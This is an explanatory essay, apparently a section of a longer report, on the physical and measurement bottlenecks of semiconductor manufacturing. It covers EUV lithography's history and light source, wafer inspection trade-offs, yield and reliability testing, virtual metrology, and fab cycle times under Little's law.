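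Chipmakers wanted shorter wavelengths because light blurs details that are much smaller than its wavelength. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line that a single exposure can print is about

k·λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Engineers can lower k by improving other parts of the process, but never below 0.25. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that came before EUV use 193-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. The first EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light with a numerical aperture of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10.

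A chipmaker can print features smaller than the DUV limit by exposing the same layer several times with different masks, but this takes longer and adds chances for defects. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that a "7-nanometre" chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV.

### Making the light and losing most of it

An EUV machine makes its light from tin because no lamp or laser can supply it directly. A generator releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second, each about 30 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that is about 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun and emits EUV light.

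EUV light has to travel through a vacuum because air absorbs it. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. A plain mirror reflects hardly any EUV light that strikes it head-on, so engineers coat each mirror with more than a hundred thin layers, mostly alternating molybdenum and silicon. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light. If each layer is about a quarter of a wavelength thick, or roughly 3.4 nanometres, these weak reflections are in step and add up to about 70% of the incoming light.

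Losing 30% once would be tolerable, but the light has to reflect about a dozen times on its way to the wafer. Hecht (2023), in *Hiroo Kinoshita*, works out how much is left:

0.7¹² ≈ 0.014

If 250 watts entered such a chain of mirrors, only about 3.5 watts would come out. If each mirror reflected 65% of the light instead of 70%, the wafer would receive less than half as much. With 70% mirrors, removing one from the chain would increase the light reaching the wafer by 43%.

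The resist on the wafer needs a certain amount of light energy, so a weaker source has to shine on each wafer for longer. With a 250-watt source, ASML's machines could print 125 wafers an hour, or one every 29 seconds. If printing time is inversely proportional to power, a 10-watt source would need 12 minutes per wafer and a 1-watt source two hours. The real times would be somewhat shorter, because part of the 29 seconds is spent moving and aligning the wafer. But at close to two hours per exposure, a wafer that needed nine EUV exposures would occupy the machine for most of a day, and no chipmaker could have made money at that rate.

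### From the first images to a consortium

In 1981, American researchers began to investigate whether soft X-rays, as they then called EUV light, could form images in microscopes and telescopes. Kinoshita, who worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT, came across a paper on the new multilayer mirrors and realised that chipmakers could use them. When he showed his images at a conference in 1986, the audience didn't believe him.

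Researchers at Bell Labs in the United States proposed a similar project to the US government that year, but the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Chipmakers went below that size in the early 2000s. Andrew Hawryluk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory presented his own EUV proposal in 1988 and got such a hostile reception that he vowed never to discuss the subject again, according to ASML's company history in *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022). A week later, a Bell Labs executive phoned him and went on to persuade the US Department of Energy to fund the research.

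Intel approved $200 million for EUV in 1992. When the Department of Energy cut its programme a few years later, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 it led the creation of EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to EUV work at three national laboratories. The investment was still risky, because an industry task force ranked EUV behind three other technologies that year.

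The consortium planned to have a machine ready for chip factories in 2004. ASML joined in 1999 and started building its own prototype in 2001, with a small team and modest resources. It shipped the first two prototypes in 2006. Jos Benschop, who ran its EUV programme, had expected volume production by that year. In 2008 one of the prototypes printed the first full-size EUV test chips. By then many experts had lost faith in the technology, and a keynote speaker had predicted in 2005 that nobody would print a wafer for profit with EUV. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, which left ASML as the only company still developing EUV machines.

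### Eight doublings of power

ASML expected the optics to be the hardest part, but the light source was harder. Several power figures come from ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the 2013 figure comes from Hecht.

| Year | Source power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1 W | First pre-production machine at a customer |
| 2013 | Just over 10 W | Result reported by Cymer, a Californian supplier |
| 2018 | 250 W | Enough for volume production |
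| 2022 | 500 W | Prototype |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | Demonstration |

The power of the EUV light source doubled about once a year between 2010 and 2018. That is fast for heavy machinery, but the source started eight doublings short of what chipmakers needed, so for most of those years the machine was useful only for research.

The jump in 2013 came from an extra laser pulse that flattens the droplet before the main pulse hits it. ASML bought Cymer that year for $2.5 billion. ASML had been short of cash, and in 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, had agreed to buy shares in the company and help pay for the research.

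More power did not help if the machine kept breaking down. Exploding tin splashes onto the nearest mirror and dims it. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives this as one reason EUV was not ready for so many years. ASML and TSMC engineers worked on the problem together in TSMC's factory. According to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, they halved the size of the droplets without losing any light, so less tin reached the mirror. Their target was 500 wafers a day for a month, and each test of that target takes a month, however clever the machine's designers are.

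Since 2018 the source has improved more slowly, with two further doublings in seven years. Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* puts the most powerful source in industrial use at 600 watts. ASML's latest commercial sources explode 60,000 droplets a second, so at 600 watts each droplet would yield about 10 millijoules of usable light. The 1,000-watt demonstration used 100,000 droplets a second, which also works out to 10 millijoules each. The higher droplet rate therefore accounts for essentially the whole gain, though ASML also needed a stronger laser and better-shaped droplets to achieve it.

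### Measuring the mirrors

A bump on a mirror changes the length of the light's path on the way in and again on the way out. A bump one nanometre high therefore shifts 13.5-nanometre light by 2 nanometres, or 15% of its wavelength, which is enough to spoil the image. The same bump would shift 193-nanometre light by only 1% of its wavelength. With errors of 0.1 nanometres, each EUV mirror shifts the light by about 1.5% of a wavelength, and a dozen mirrors with independent errors shift it by about 5% (1.5% times the square root of 12).

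ZEISS, the optics company that makes these mirrors, can remove only the bumps it can detect. Erik Loopstra, who helped lead ASML's research on the optics, told Hecht, "Everything you can measure, you can manufacture." The development of the mirrors supports this view. ZEISS held its first EUV workshop in 1995, had optics for a small image in 1999 and for a full-size one in 2006, and delivered the first production set in 2012. Optics dropped off ASML's list of critical problems long before the light source did.

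Loopstra's rule fits the light source less well. Engineers could measure the source's power during the years it was stuck at a few watts, but the measurements didn't show them how to get more light out of a droplet. The rule seems to work best for shapes, because an accurate map of a surface also shows where to remove material. Whitworth's workers used the same principle when they scraped the coloured spots off a plate.

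### What caused the delay

None of these histories breaks the delay down by cause, so any breakdown is an inference from the dates. The causes also overlapped, so the years for each can't be added up to get the total delay.

| Cause | When it mattered most | How much better reasoning could have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief and lack of funding | 1986–1997 | Most of it |
| Design and calculation | Throughout | Much of it |
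| Building and testing hardware | 2001–2018 | Some, through fewer trials |
| Suppliers and customers | 1997–2019 | Some |
| No urgent need | Until about 2014 | None, and it made the wait longer |

The delay caused by disbelief is the easiest to blame on poor reasoning. When the reviewers predicted that chip features would stop shrinking at 0.1 micrometres, Kinoshita had already made an image and features had been shrinking steadily for more than twenty years. A better reasoner would probably have funded a serious programme by the late 1980s.

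Some of the design choices look avoidable. EUV LLC's researchers compared six approaches every six months, and the tin plasma source they eventually chose had started in last place. With better simulations, researchers might have picked it earlier, or thought to flatten the tin droplets years before 2013. ASML now expects AI to cut the time for one simulation of a light source component from 24 hours to seconds, so that its engineers can try many more designs before they build one.

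The engineers would still have needed to build and test the most promising designs. A set of mirrors takes months to make, and tin contamination shows up only after a machine has run for some time. If each redesign took three months to build and one month to test, twenty rounds in a row would take almost seven years. If better reasoning cut the number of rounds to five, the work would take 20 months, and only faster building or shorter tests could reduce that further.

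An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers. Chipmakers also had to adapt their masks, resists and design software, and a change in one often meant changing the others. Benschop says chipmakers took one or two generations of chips to learn to use the machine. Better planning might have shortened this process, but some of the obstacles were political. The US government wouldn't let EUV LLC license its technology to Japanese toolmakers, and the consortium's former head later blamed this restriction for the lack of competition.

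The last cause of EUV's delay was a reduced need for it, which, unlike the other causes, came from good reasoning. In the mid-1990s the industry expected to need a new kind of lithography by 2005. Nikon tried 157-nanometre light, which required lenses made of a brittle crystal, and gave up in 2005 after the industry had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Burn Lin of TSMC suggested keeping the 193-nanometre light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the wavelength by a factor of about 1.44, to 134 nanometres, so this gave finer detail than 157-nanometre light would have, with lenses that companies already knew how to make. Chips kept improving without EUV, and the pressure to finish it eased. According to Hacker, EUV became urgent again only around 2014, when Apple was pressing TSMC for faster chips.

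This makes the 33 years a poor measure of how long physical work delayed computing. Chipmakers had little use for EUV during the first 20 years. Benschop estimates that it arrived about 13 years late, and chipmakers made up for much of that delay by using older machines in clever ways.

By a rough calculation, better reasoning might have cut the 33 years by about half. If a programme as large as the 1997 one had begun in 1988, and better designs had removed a third of the 22 years that the work took from 1997, EUV would have been ready in about 2003. The third is a guess. A saving of a tenth would give 2008, and two thirds would give 1995. Even 2003 may be too optimistic, since it assumes that the lasers, polishing machines and computers of the 1990s were good enough.

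### High-numerical-aperture EUV

The next version of EUV provides a test, because nobody doubted it was possible and customers were ordering machines before it was proven. ASML kept the wavelength and raised the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula above lowers the limit from about 10 nanometres to 6. The optics needed larger changes than the light source, and Benschop says ASML and ZEISS had to find completely new ways to make and measure the lens.

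In 2022 ASML planned to ship the first High NA EUV machines at the end of 2023 and expected volume production in 2025. Intel finished installing the first one in April 2024. In July 2026 Intel began using High NA EUV for volume production of some laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). This was about a year behind schedule and 27 months after the first installation. The original EUV was 13 years behind schedule and took about nine years to go from first installation to first product.

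The comparison makes the new machine look slightly better than it should, because Intel doesn't need it to make these processors. Intel can print the same layers on its older EUV machines, as The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* points out. It was largely using the processors to gain experience. By September 2026, Intel had put more than a million wafers through its high-NA machines, including those for testing and research, according to ASML (2026). Even with money, customers and a known light source, the last stage took over two years and many wafers.

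Cost may now limit the use of high-NA EUV machines more than technical difficulty does. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, gives a price of about $380 million and cites an estimate that one high-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure. A high-NA exposure therefore saves money only if it replaces at least three ordinary ones. High-NA optics also cover half the area in one exposure, 429 square millimetres instead of 858. The largest AI processors do not fit in the smaller area, so a chipmaker has to print them in two halves and join the patterns accurately. Larger masks would avoid this, but ASML is targeting 2033 for high-NA EUV with such masks, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

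Adoption of high-NA EUV is spreading nonetheless. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) counts ten machines running at four customers and three more on the way. Leong (2026) reports in *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* that Samsung and TSMC have both committed to using the technology.

### China's attempt to reproduce EUV

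China is trying to build its own EUV machine, which is already known to be possible. ASML has never sold one to a Chinese customer, and export controls forbid it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025, about six years into a government programme. The team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted one by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

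If those dates hold, China will have taken nine to eleven years to print its first working chips. ASML took eleven years, from the start of its programme in 1997 to the test chips of 2008. This suggests that knowing the solution, and hiring people who had helped to find it, saved surprisingly little time. But the two milestones may not be equivalent, and China has to replace nearly every supplier, whereas ASML could work with ZEISS and the American laboratories.

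China's largest gap is in optics. Even its leading DUV machine reportedly depends on ZEISS lenses (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). China began making water-immersion DUV machines in 2026, but James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts its output at five DUV machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

The light source also needs more development. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt prototype and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. Cymer and ASML took about five years to get from just over 10 watts to 250, so that schedule is possible if Langdao Silex can match their pace. But the light source is only one part of a machine, and experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap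 with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable machine within the next decade.

Extreme ultraviolet lithography is difficult partly because it depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese competitor that he couldn't copy ASML's machines even if he had the blueprints. In Shenzhen, about a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk. An AI could learn a lot from those recordings, but somebody has to handle the parts first.

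### New light sources

Several companies want to replace exploding tin with a particle accelerator, which would produce light without splashing metal onto the mirrors. Bell Labs had already used an accelerator for its early EUV experiments, and ASML's European consortium considered one in the late 1990s.

xLight, an American startup chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, was raising $350 million for such a source in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. It wants to supply light as a shared utility, instead of giving every machine its own source, and hopes for an agreement with ASML, as Liang (2026) reports in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. That would let xLight keep the mirrors, masks and resists that took decades to develop. ASML prefers to keep improving its tin source. In September 2026 it turned away from an accelerator-based approach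 that Elon Musk supports, as Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*.

Substrate, another American startup, has a more ambitious plan to build its own lithography machine around X-rays from an accelerator. If the plan works, Substrate could avoid ASML altogether, but it would have to solve many more problems than the light source. IBM and NTT abandoned an earlier form of X-ray lithography because they couldn't make good enough masks.

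Neither company has yet printed chips in volume. Even if one succeeds, its brighter source would mainly increase throughput. At 125 wafers an hour, exposing one layer on a wafer already takes less than half a minute. Making EUV exposure instantaneous would therefore cut about four minutes from the months that a chip with nine EUV layers spends in the factory.

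## Measurement inside the chip factory

After a machine prints a layer on a wafer, engineers have to check whether the layer came out right. They measure the width of the lines, the thickness of each film, and the overlay, which is how accurately a layer lines up with the one beneath. They also measure the shape of three-dimensional structures, some of which are buried under later layers. They search for defects, such as a broken line or a speck of dirt, and for flaws in the masks.

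These errors add up. If a line is 1 nanometre too wide and 2 nanometres out of place, one of its edges is 2.5 nanometres from where it should be, which may be enough for it to touch a neighbouring line. According to NIST, a modern chip may contain over 100 billion devices, each less than 50 atoms across.

imec's *Linking metrology needs to the evolving logic technology roadmap* (2026), by researchers at a Belgian chip research centre, separates measurement from inspection. Measurement has to give an accurate number at chosen places. Inspection has to find a fault that could be anywhere on the wafer, and this is where speed becomes the bigger problem.

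### How the instruments work

A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons across the wafer, point by point. The beam knocks electrons out of the surface, and a detector counts them. Edges give off more electrons than flat areas, so the two sides of a line appear as bright stripes. Software then measures the distance between the stripes.

The beam can change the sample, though. It shrinks resist, and the high-energy beams that reach the bottom of deep holes can damage the circuit. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Metrology* (2023), an industry survey of measurement needs, notes that engineers can often predict the shrinkage and correct for it. Chipmakers are considering using the high-energy beams on test patterns or chips they are willing to sacrifice.

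Scatterometry can measure lines that are too narrow for light to image clearly. An instrument shines light of many colours on a patch of identical lines and records how much of each colour comes back. Software then looks for the line shape that best fits these measurements. The method is fast, doesn't damage the lines, and works for profiles as deep as 10 micrometres, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *3D Metrology Meets Its Match In 3D Chips And Packages*. But it gives only an average over the patch, and the answer depends on a model. With as many as ten unknowns in the model, two different shapes can produce nearly the same light, so engineers regularly check the results with another instrument.

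X-ray scattering uses X-rays with a wavelength below 0.1 nanometres, which pass through the whole wafer and can reveal buried structures. The instrument tilts the wafer through a series of angles, and software calculates the structures' shape from how the scattering pattern changes. The signal grows with the square of a structure's height, so a memory structure 50 times as tall as a transistor gives 2,500 times as much signal. Chipmakers already use the method on tall memory structures. For processors, IEEE estimated in 2023 that X-ray sources would have to be at least 100 times as bright to finish a measurement within a minute.

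An atomic force microscope moves a sharp tip over the surface and records how the tip rises and falls. It measures height regardless of the material, so engineers use it to check other instruments. But the tip wears out, a wide tip can't reach the bottom of a narrow trench, and a thin one bends.

To see the layers inside a transistor in full detail, engineers cut out a slice less than about 100 nanometres thick, which destroys the chip, and send electrons through the slice in a transmission electron microscope.

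Masks need their own inspection because a flaw in a mask prints on every wafer, whereas a speck on a wafer usually ruins only one chip. An EUV mask is a mirror, and a bump beneath its reflecting layers can spoil the image even if the pattern on top is perfect. Microscopes that use ordinary light or electrons can miss such a bump, so special instruments illuminate the mask with the same EUV light as the lithography machine and compare the reflection with that from an identical area or with the design. A chipmaker can also print a test wafer and look for faults that repeat, but this takes longer.

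The figures below are typical values, and individual instruments vary a good deal.

| Instrument | Finest detail | Speed | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical inspection | Less sensitive to defects below 20 nm | Whole wafers | None |
| Scatterometry | Changes of under 1 nm in an average shape | Seconds per patch | None |
| Scanning electron microscope | About 1 nm | Small areas quickly, whole wafers very slowly | Shrinks resist, and strong beams can damage circuits |
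| X-ray scattering | Structures of 1–100 nm | Fast enough for tall memory, too slow for most processors | Little known damage |
| Atomic force microscope | Under 1 nm in height | About 1 square micrometre a second | Usually none |
| Transmission electron microscope | About 0.1 nm | Hours, including preparation | Destroys it |
| EUV mask inspection | Tens of nm on the mask | Hours per mask | None |

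### Resolution against speed

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, or 7 × 10¹⁴ pixels if each pixel is 10 nanometres across. An electron microscope that records 100 million pixels a second would need about 82 days to image one layer of one wafer. With 5-nanometre pixels, it would need almost eleven months. An atomic force microscope would need more than 2,000 years at the speed given in the table.

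Scanning faster makes the image noisier because fewer electrons reach each pixel, and they arrive at random. If a pixel receives N electrons on average, the actual number typically varies by about √N, so the relative noise is 1/√N. A beam of one nanoampere delivers about 6.2 billion electrons a second, or 62 per pixel at the speed above. If the detector counts about one electron for each that arrives, the noise is 13%. Scanning ten times as fast would leave about six electrons per pixel and raise the noise to 40%.

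Even rare errors matter when there are so many pixels. Suppose software flags every pixel that is at least five standard deviations too bright. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it will exceed that threshold in about one in 3.5 million pixels, causing 200 million false alarms per wafer. Raising the threshold to seven standard deviations reduces this to about 900, few enough to check again. But with 13% noise, a one-pixel defect would have to be about 90% brighter than its surroundings to be flagged. Larger defects are easier to find because averaging over nine pixels cuts the noise to a third.

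AI can also remove some of the noise from electron images, as imec describes. This works because most of a chip's pattern is predictable. But a rare defect is the least predictable part of the image, so the software might remove it along with the noise.

A stronger beam would put more electrons in each pixel, but electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam is harder to keep narrow. The alternative is to use many beams at once. A hundred beams at the original speed would scan the wafer in about 20 hours, and about 2,000 would scan it in one hour. According to imec, recent demonstrations of multi-beam inspection have found tiny defects at very high throughput.

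Factories inspect only a small sample of their wafers' area with electron microscopes. Sampling works for film thickness, which usually changes gradually across a wafer, so a few dozen points may be enough. But it works badly for random defects. A wafer with 0.1 defects per square centimetre has about 70 in total. Scanning 1% of its area takes 20 hours with one beam and has about an even chance of missing them all.

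Engineers can inspect a wafer faster with the same electron microscope if they know where to look. Optical inspection can search the whole wafer for suspicious spots for the microscope to examine, and simulations can identify which parts of a design are most likely to print badly. If better software could narrow the search to a thousandth of the wafer, a single beam would finish in two hours. More intelligence would probably save the most inspection time by narrowing the search in this way.

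It would help less with the random defects that EUV light causes. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon of 193-nanometre light, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. The number of photons varies from place to place for the same reason that electron counts do, and this variation occasionally breaks a line or joins two lines. These defects can be 10 nanometres across or smaller, too small for optical inspection to find reliably, and nobody can predict exactly where they will appear.

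Noise can also make a good pattern look bad. The edges of a printed line are slightly rough, and errors in locating them add to the apparent roughness:

measured² = actual² + noise²

If the actual roughness is 1.5 nanometres and the noise is 2 nanometres, the microscope will measure 2.5 nanometres. Engineers can subtract the noise if they know how large it is. IEEE puts the noise at roughly 0.5 to 2 nanometres, which is enough to hide the real roughness in some cases.

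Inspecting an entire mask is much more practical than inspecting an entire wafer. One exposure covers about 1/82 of the wafer's area, and the pattern on the mask is four times as large as the printed one, so the inspection pixels can be four times as wide. Searching a mask for flaws that would print at 10 nanometres therefore takes about 1/82 as many pixels as searching a wafer for flaws of that size, or about one day at 100 million pixels a second. That day is worthwhile because one mask can print thousands of wafers.

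### Yield and yield learning

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If fatal defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A gets A·D of them on average. The chance that it gets none is

yield = e^(−A·D)

An 8 cm² chip is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, its yield is 45%. Halving the defect density raises the yield to 67%, so the factory gets about 50% more good chips without buying another machine. For a 1 cm² chip, the same improvement raises the yield only from 90% to 95%.

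The formula underestimates yield in real factories, because defects tend to cluster and several may land on the same chip. Chipmakers also include spare circuits, or sell chips with some parts switched off, so that some defective chips are still usable. But the formula still explains why the makers of large AI chips care so much about defects. Yield can't exceed 100%, so a factory that starts at 45% can increase its output at most 2.2-fold by reducing defects, and a new manufacturing process usually brings new ones.

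Engineers improve yield by making wafers, measuring them, finding the cause of the faults and changing the process. Suppose tests show that chips near the edge of the wafer often fail. The engineers compare the failures with earlier inspection images and find broken connections in one layer. They check which machines handled those wafers, cut a slice from a bad chip, and see that one machine etched too shallowly near the edge. They adjust the machine and process more wafers to see whether the change worked.

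AI could greatly speed up the diagnosis. According to NIST, a factory can generate 15 terabytes of data a day, much of it poorly used. But diagnosis often still involves taking the product apart. In 2023, David Fromm, head of engineering at the packaging company Promex, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Governments Begin To Shape Metrology Directions*, "We're really just tearing things apart to see what broke."

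If engineers learn only from finished chips, each round of experiments still includes the months that a wafer spends in the factory. They can shorten a round by running wafers through only the few steps they want to study. If a full pass takes twelve weeks and a partial one takes a week, they can complete about 50 rounds a year instead of four. A partial pass won't reveal problems that depend on later steps, so they also need some full passes.

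Confirming a small improvement also takes many chips. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in yield from 45% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need about 1,600 chips from each version of the process. At 70 chips per wafer, that is more than 20 wafers for each version, and the true number is higher because chips on the same wafer share many problems. The factory can process these wafers together, so the test mostly takes capacity rather than time. If connections fail because their holes are etched too shallow, measuring the depth of a few holes may reveal as much as hundreds of pass-or-fail results.

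### Reliability tests

A chip that works on its first day may fail a year later. Its insulating films slowly break down, and electric current pushes metal atoms out of place in the wires. Engineers speed up this ageing with heat and high voltage. For many kinds of ageing, the speed-up from heat is close to

e^((E/k)·(1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

where T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant. E, the activation energy, measures how strongly the ageing depends on heat. With a typical value of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 55 °C ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C. A test of 1,000 hours, about six weeks, then represents almost nine years of use.

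AI chips often run hotter than this, which leaves less room to speed up the test. For a chip that normally runs at 85 °C, testing at 125 °C speeds things up only about tenfold, so simulating ten years of use would take about a year. If a higher voltage made the test another ten times faster, it would take a little over five weeks.

The result is sensitive to E. For the chip that runs at 55 °C, 1,000 hours of testing represents about 2.6 years of normal use if E is 0.5, and about 31 years if E is 0.9. Engineers estimate E by testing at several temperatures, and the test closest to the normal operating temperature takes the longest.

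Too much heat in a test can also cause a different failure from the one that would occur in use. Suppose a chip at 55 °C would wear out from one cause after 10 years and from another after 100, with activation energies of 0.3 and 1.0 eV. At 175 °C, the first would take seven months and the second less than three days. The test would reveal only the second cause, and engineers who fixed it would still have a chip that failed after 10 years. Extreme heat can also soften the package, which may never happen in normal use.

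A better theory of ageing would help engineers choose the right tests and interpret small changes before a chip fails, but they would still need to test it on real chips, especially for a new material. The number of chips tested also limits what they can learn. A common qualification test uses 77 chips from each of three production batches. If none of the 231 fails, engineers can conclude only that the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1.3%, by the 3/n rule.

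Since a data centre can replace failed chips, a company in a hurry could use new chips while testing continued. The danger is that a fault could wear out most of them at about the same time.

### Measurement gaps since 2022

In 2022, NIST warned that American chipmakers were relying on workarounds and inadequate measuring tools, even though measurement and inspection equipment made up as much as 30% of the tools in a factory. Of the seven "grand challenges" it set out, three concerned the measurement of materials, future chips and packaging. Two called for better simulation of chip designs and manufacturing, and the other two were standards and security. NIST highlighted buried three-dimensional structures as a problem because no one instrument could make all the measurements they needed.

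NIST's *Metrology Gaps in the Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2023) turned the challenges into ten research priorities, drawn from 32 more specific aims. Several of these aims addressed the conflict between detail and speed, including faster ways to find defects without destroying the sample, better measurement of buried features, and statistical methods for the rare but catastrophic defects of EUV lithography.

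Industry specialists disagreed about how serious the gaps were. Chris Mack of Fractilia, which makes software for measuring chip patterns, told Semiconductor Engineering that electron microscopes were still too slow to inspect every chip on a production wafer, and that their resolution was improving much more slowly than chip features were shrinking. Samuel Lesko of Bruker thought that existing technology could probably handle the next kind of transistor, though some methods still needed confirmation. Bruker makes and sells measuring instruments, so Lesko had a commercial interest in that view but also direct knowledge of what the instruments could do.

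*International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) covers new devices, new materials and the control of manufacturing, the same broad aims as the previous edition. In 2026 imec still listed finding tiny defects on large wafers and measuring structures beneath opaque materials among the main challenges. It now also expects factories to measure the edges and backs of wafers, because chipmakers are starting to put wiring on the back. Instruments are improving through the use of multiple beams in electron microscopes, several tips in atomic force microscopes, and shorter wavelengths of light.

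imec's history of the past 40 years suggests that new chip designs often need new ways of measuring. X-ray instruments entered the factory when chipmakers began to strain silicon and use new insulators. When they put water between the lens and the wafer, bubbles created a new kind of defect to look for. An AI that invented an unusual transistor might therefore also have to invent a way to measure it. IEEE points out that instrument makers need early samples of new materials and structures to develop their tools, so the measurement can't be fully ready before somebody has made the first devices.

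### Predicting measurements from machine data

Chipmakers can avoid some measurements by predicting their results. Factory machines constantly record conditions such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. In virtual metrology, a model uses these records to predict properties such as film thickness or etch depth. Engineers first have to measure some wafers to train the model.

*Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) tested nine models on 3,622 wafers from six production conditions. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of data, had the lowest average error in all six. It needed no retraining. Given measured wafers from each process as examples, it predicted the results for others in one to six seconds per wafer.

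Its errors were still large, at 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the real measurements. If those measurements follow a normal distribution, always guessing the average would give an error of about 80%. The model therefore cut the error by about a seventh in the worst case and by more than half in the best. Predictions this accurate could help engineers notice an unusual wafer, but they couldn't replace precise measurement in every process.

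More real measurements made the predictions better. In one heating process, the typical error was 0.76 with 30 measured wafers and 0.32 with 393. In an etching process, increasing the number of measured wafers from 30 to 985 lowered the error by only about a fifth. Li and colleagues mixed earlier and later wafers in their tests, which they acknowledge may overstate accuracy for future production. They describe an older model whose average error rose from 10 to 44 when a factory introduced a new product, even though the etching recipe stayed the same.

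In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Samsung engineers, kept the wafers in two sets of etching data in order. They trained models on the first quarter of each set and tested them on the last 60%. Four of the models received no measurements after training. On the smaller set, all four did worse than always guessing the average value for the test wafers. On the larger set, the best of the four explained only 4% of the variation.

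The team's own method predicts each wafer's measurement, then uses the real measurement to correct later predictions. It explained 96% of the variation on the smaller set and 21% on the larger. Without the part that tracks each machine's recent errors, it did worse than a constant guess on both sets, so most of its success came from the real measurements.

However, the test supplied a real measurement for every wafer. A factory that did the same would get its predictions sooner, but it wouldn't make fewer measurements. Choi and colleagues don't show how well the method would work if the factory measured only one wafer in 25, or if the results arrived a day late.

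A factory with limited equipment might do better by choosing carefully which wafers to measure. In one of the heating processes that Li and colleagues studied, the model's error with 30 measured wafers ranged from 0.43 to 0.79, depending on which 30 it received. Those wafers were selected at random, and it is still unknown whether choosing them deliberately would consistently do better.

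## Records of chip production and factory building

A wafer spends months in a fab, much of it waiting for a machine. Chipmakers usually express this cycle time in days per mask layer. A layer is one round of printing a pattern and processing the wafer to match it. A common rule of thumb for ordinary wafers is 1 to 1.5 days per layer. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in a March 2026 interview (*Dylan Patel — Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that TSMC's "3-nanometre" process has about 70 layers. At that rate, a wafer would need 70 to 105 days, or 10 to 15 weeks.

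Exposure to light takes up very little of that time. By Dylan Patel's figures, the 20 layers that use EUV need about 16 minutes of exposure in total.

### Why a busy fab is slow

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little proved a simple law about queues:

work in progress = throughput × cycle time

If a fab finishes 1,000 wafers a day and each one takes 90 days, there are 90,000 unfinished wafers in the building. This follows from Little's law, which holds for long-run averages in any steady system, in whatever order the fab processes its wafers. If the fab's slowest machines are already working all the time, starting more wafers doesn't raise its output. The extra wafers join the queue, and every wafer takes longer.

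The length of the queues depends on how busy the machines are and how irregular the work is. For a single machine, a standard approximation is

average wait = V · u/(1 − u) · processing time

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. V measures irregularity. It is 0 if wafers arrive and finish like clockwork, and 1 if both are completely random. The wait grows without limit as u approaches 1, because a machine with no spare time can never catch up after a breakdown.

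Suppose a fab can process at most 1,000 wafers a day, each wafer needs 30 days of processing in total, and V is 0.25 at every machine:

| Machines busy | Wafers finished per day | Cycle time | Wafers in the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 700 | 48 days | 33,000 |
| 80% | 800 | 60 days | 48,000 |
| 90% | 900 | 98 days | 88,000 |
| 95% | 950 | 173 days | 164,000 |

Raising machine utilization from 80% to 95% increases output by 19% but almost triples the cycle time. Real fabs have several machines of most types, which shortens the queues, but the pattern is the same. Chipmakers accept long queues because leaving their expensive machines idle costs more than making wafers wait.

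Both money and intelligence can shorten the wait. A company could buy spare machines and run them all at 70% utilization. Better scheduling and earlier warning of breakdowns would make the work more regular. Halving V would cut the cycle time at 90% utilization from 98 days to 64 without any loss of output. Neither approach would change the 30 days of processing.

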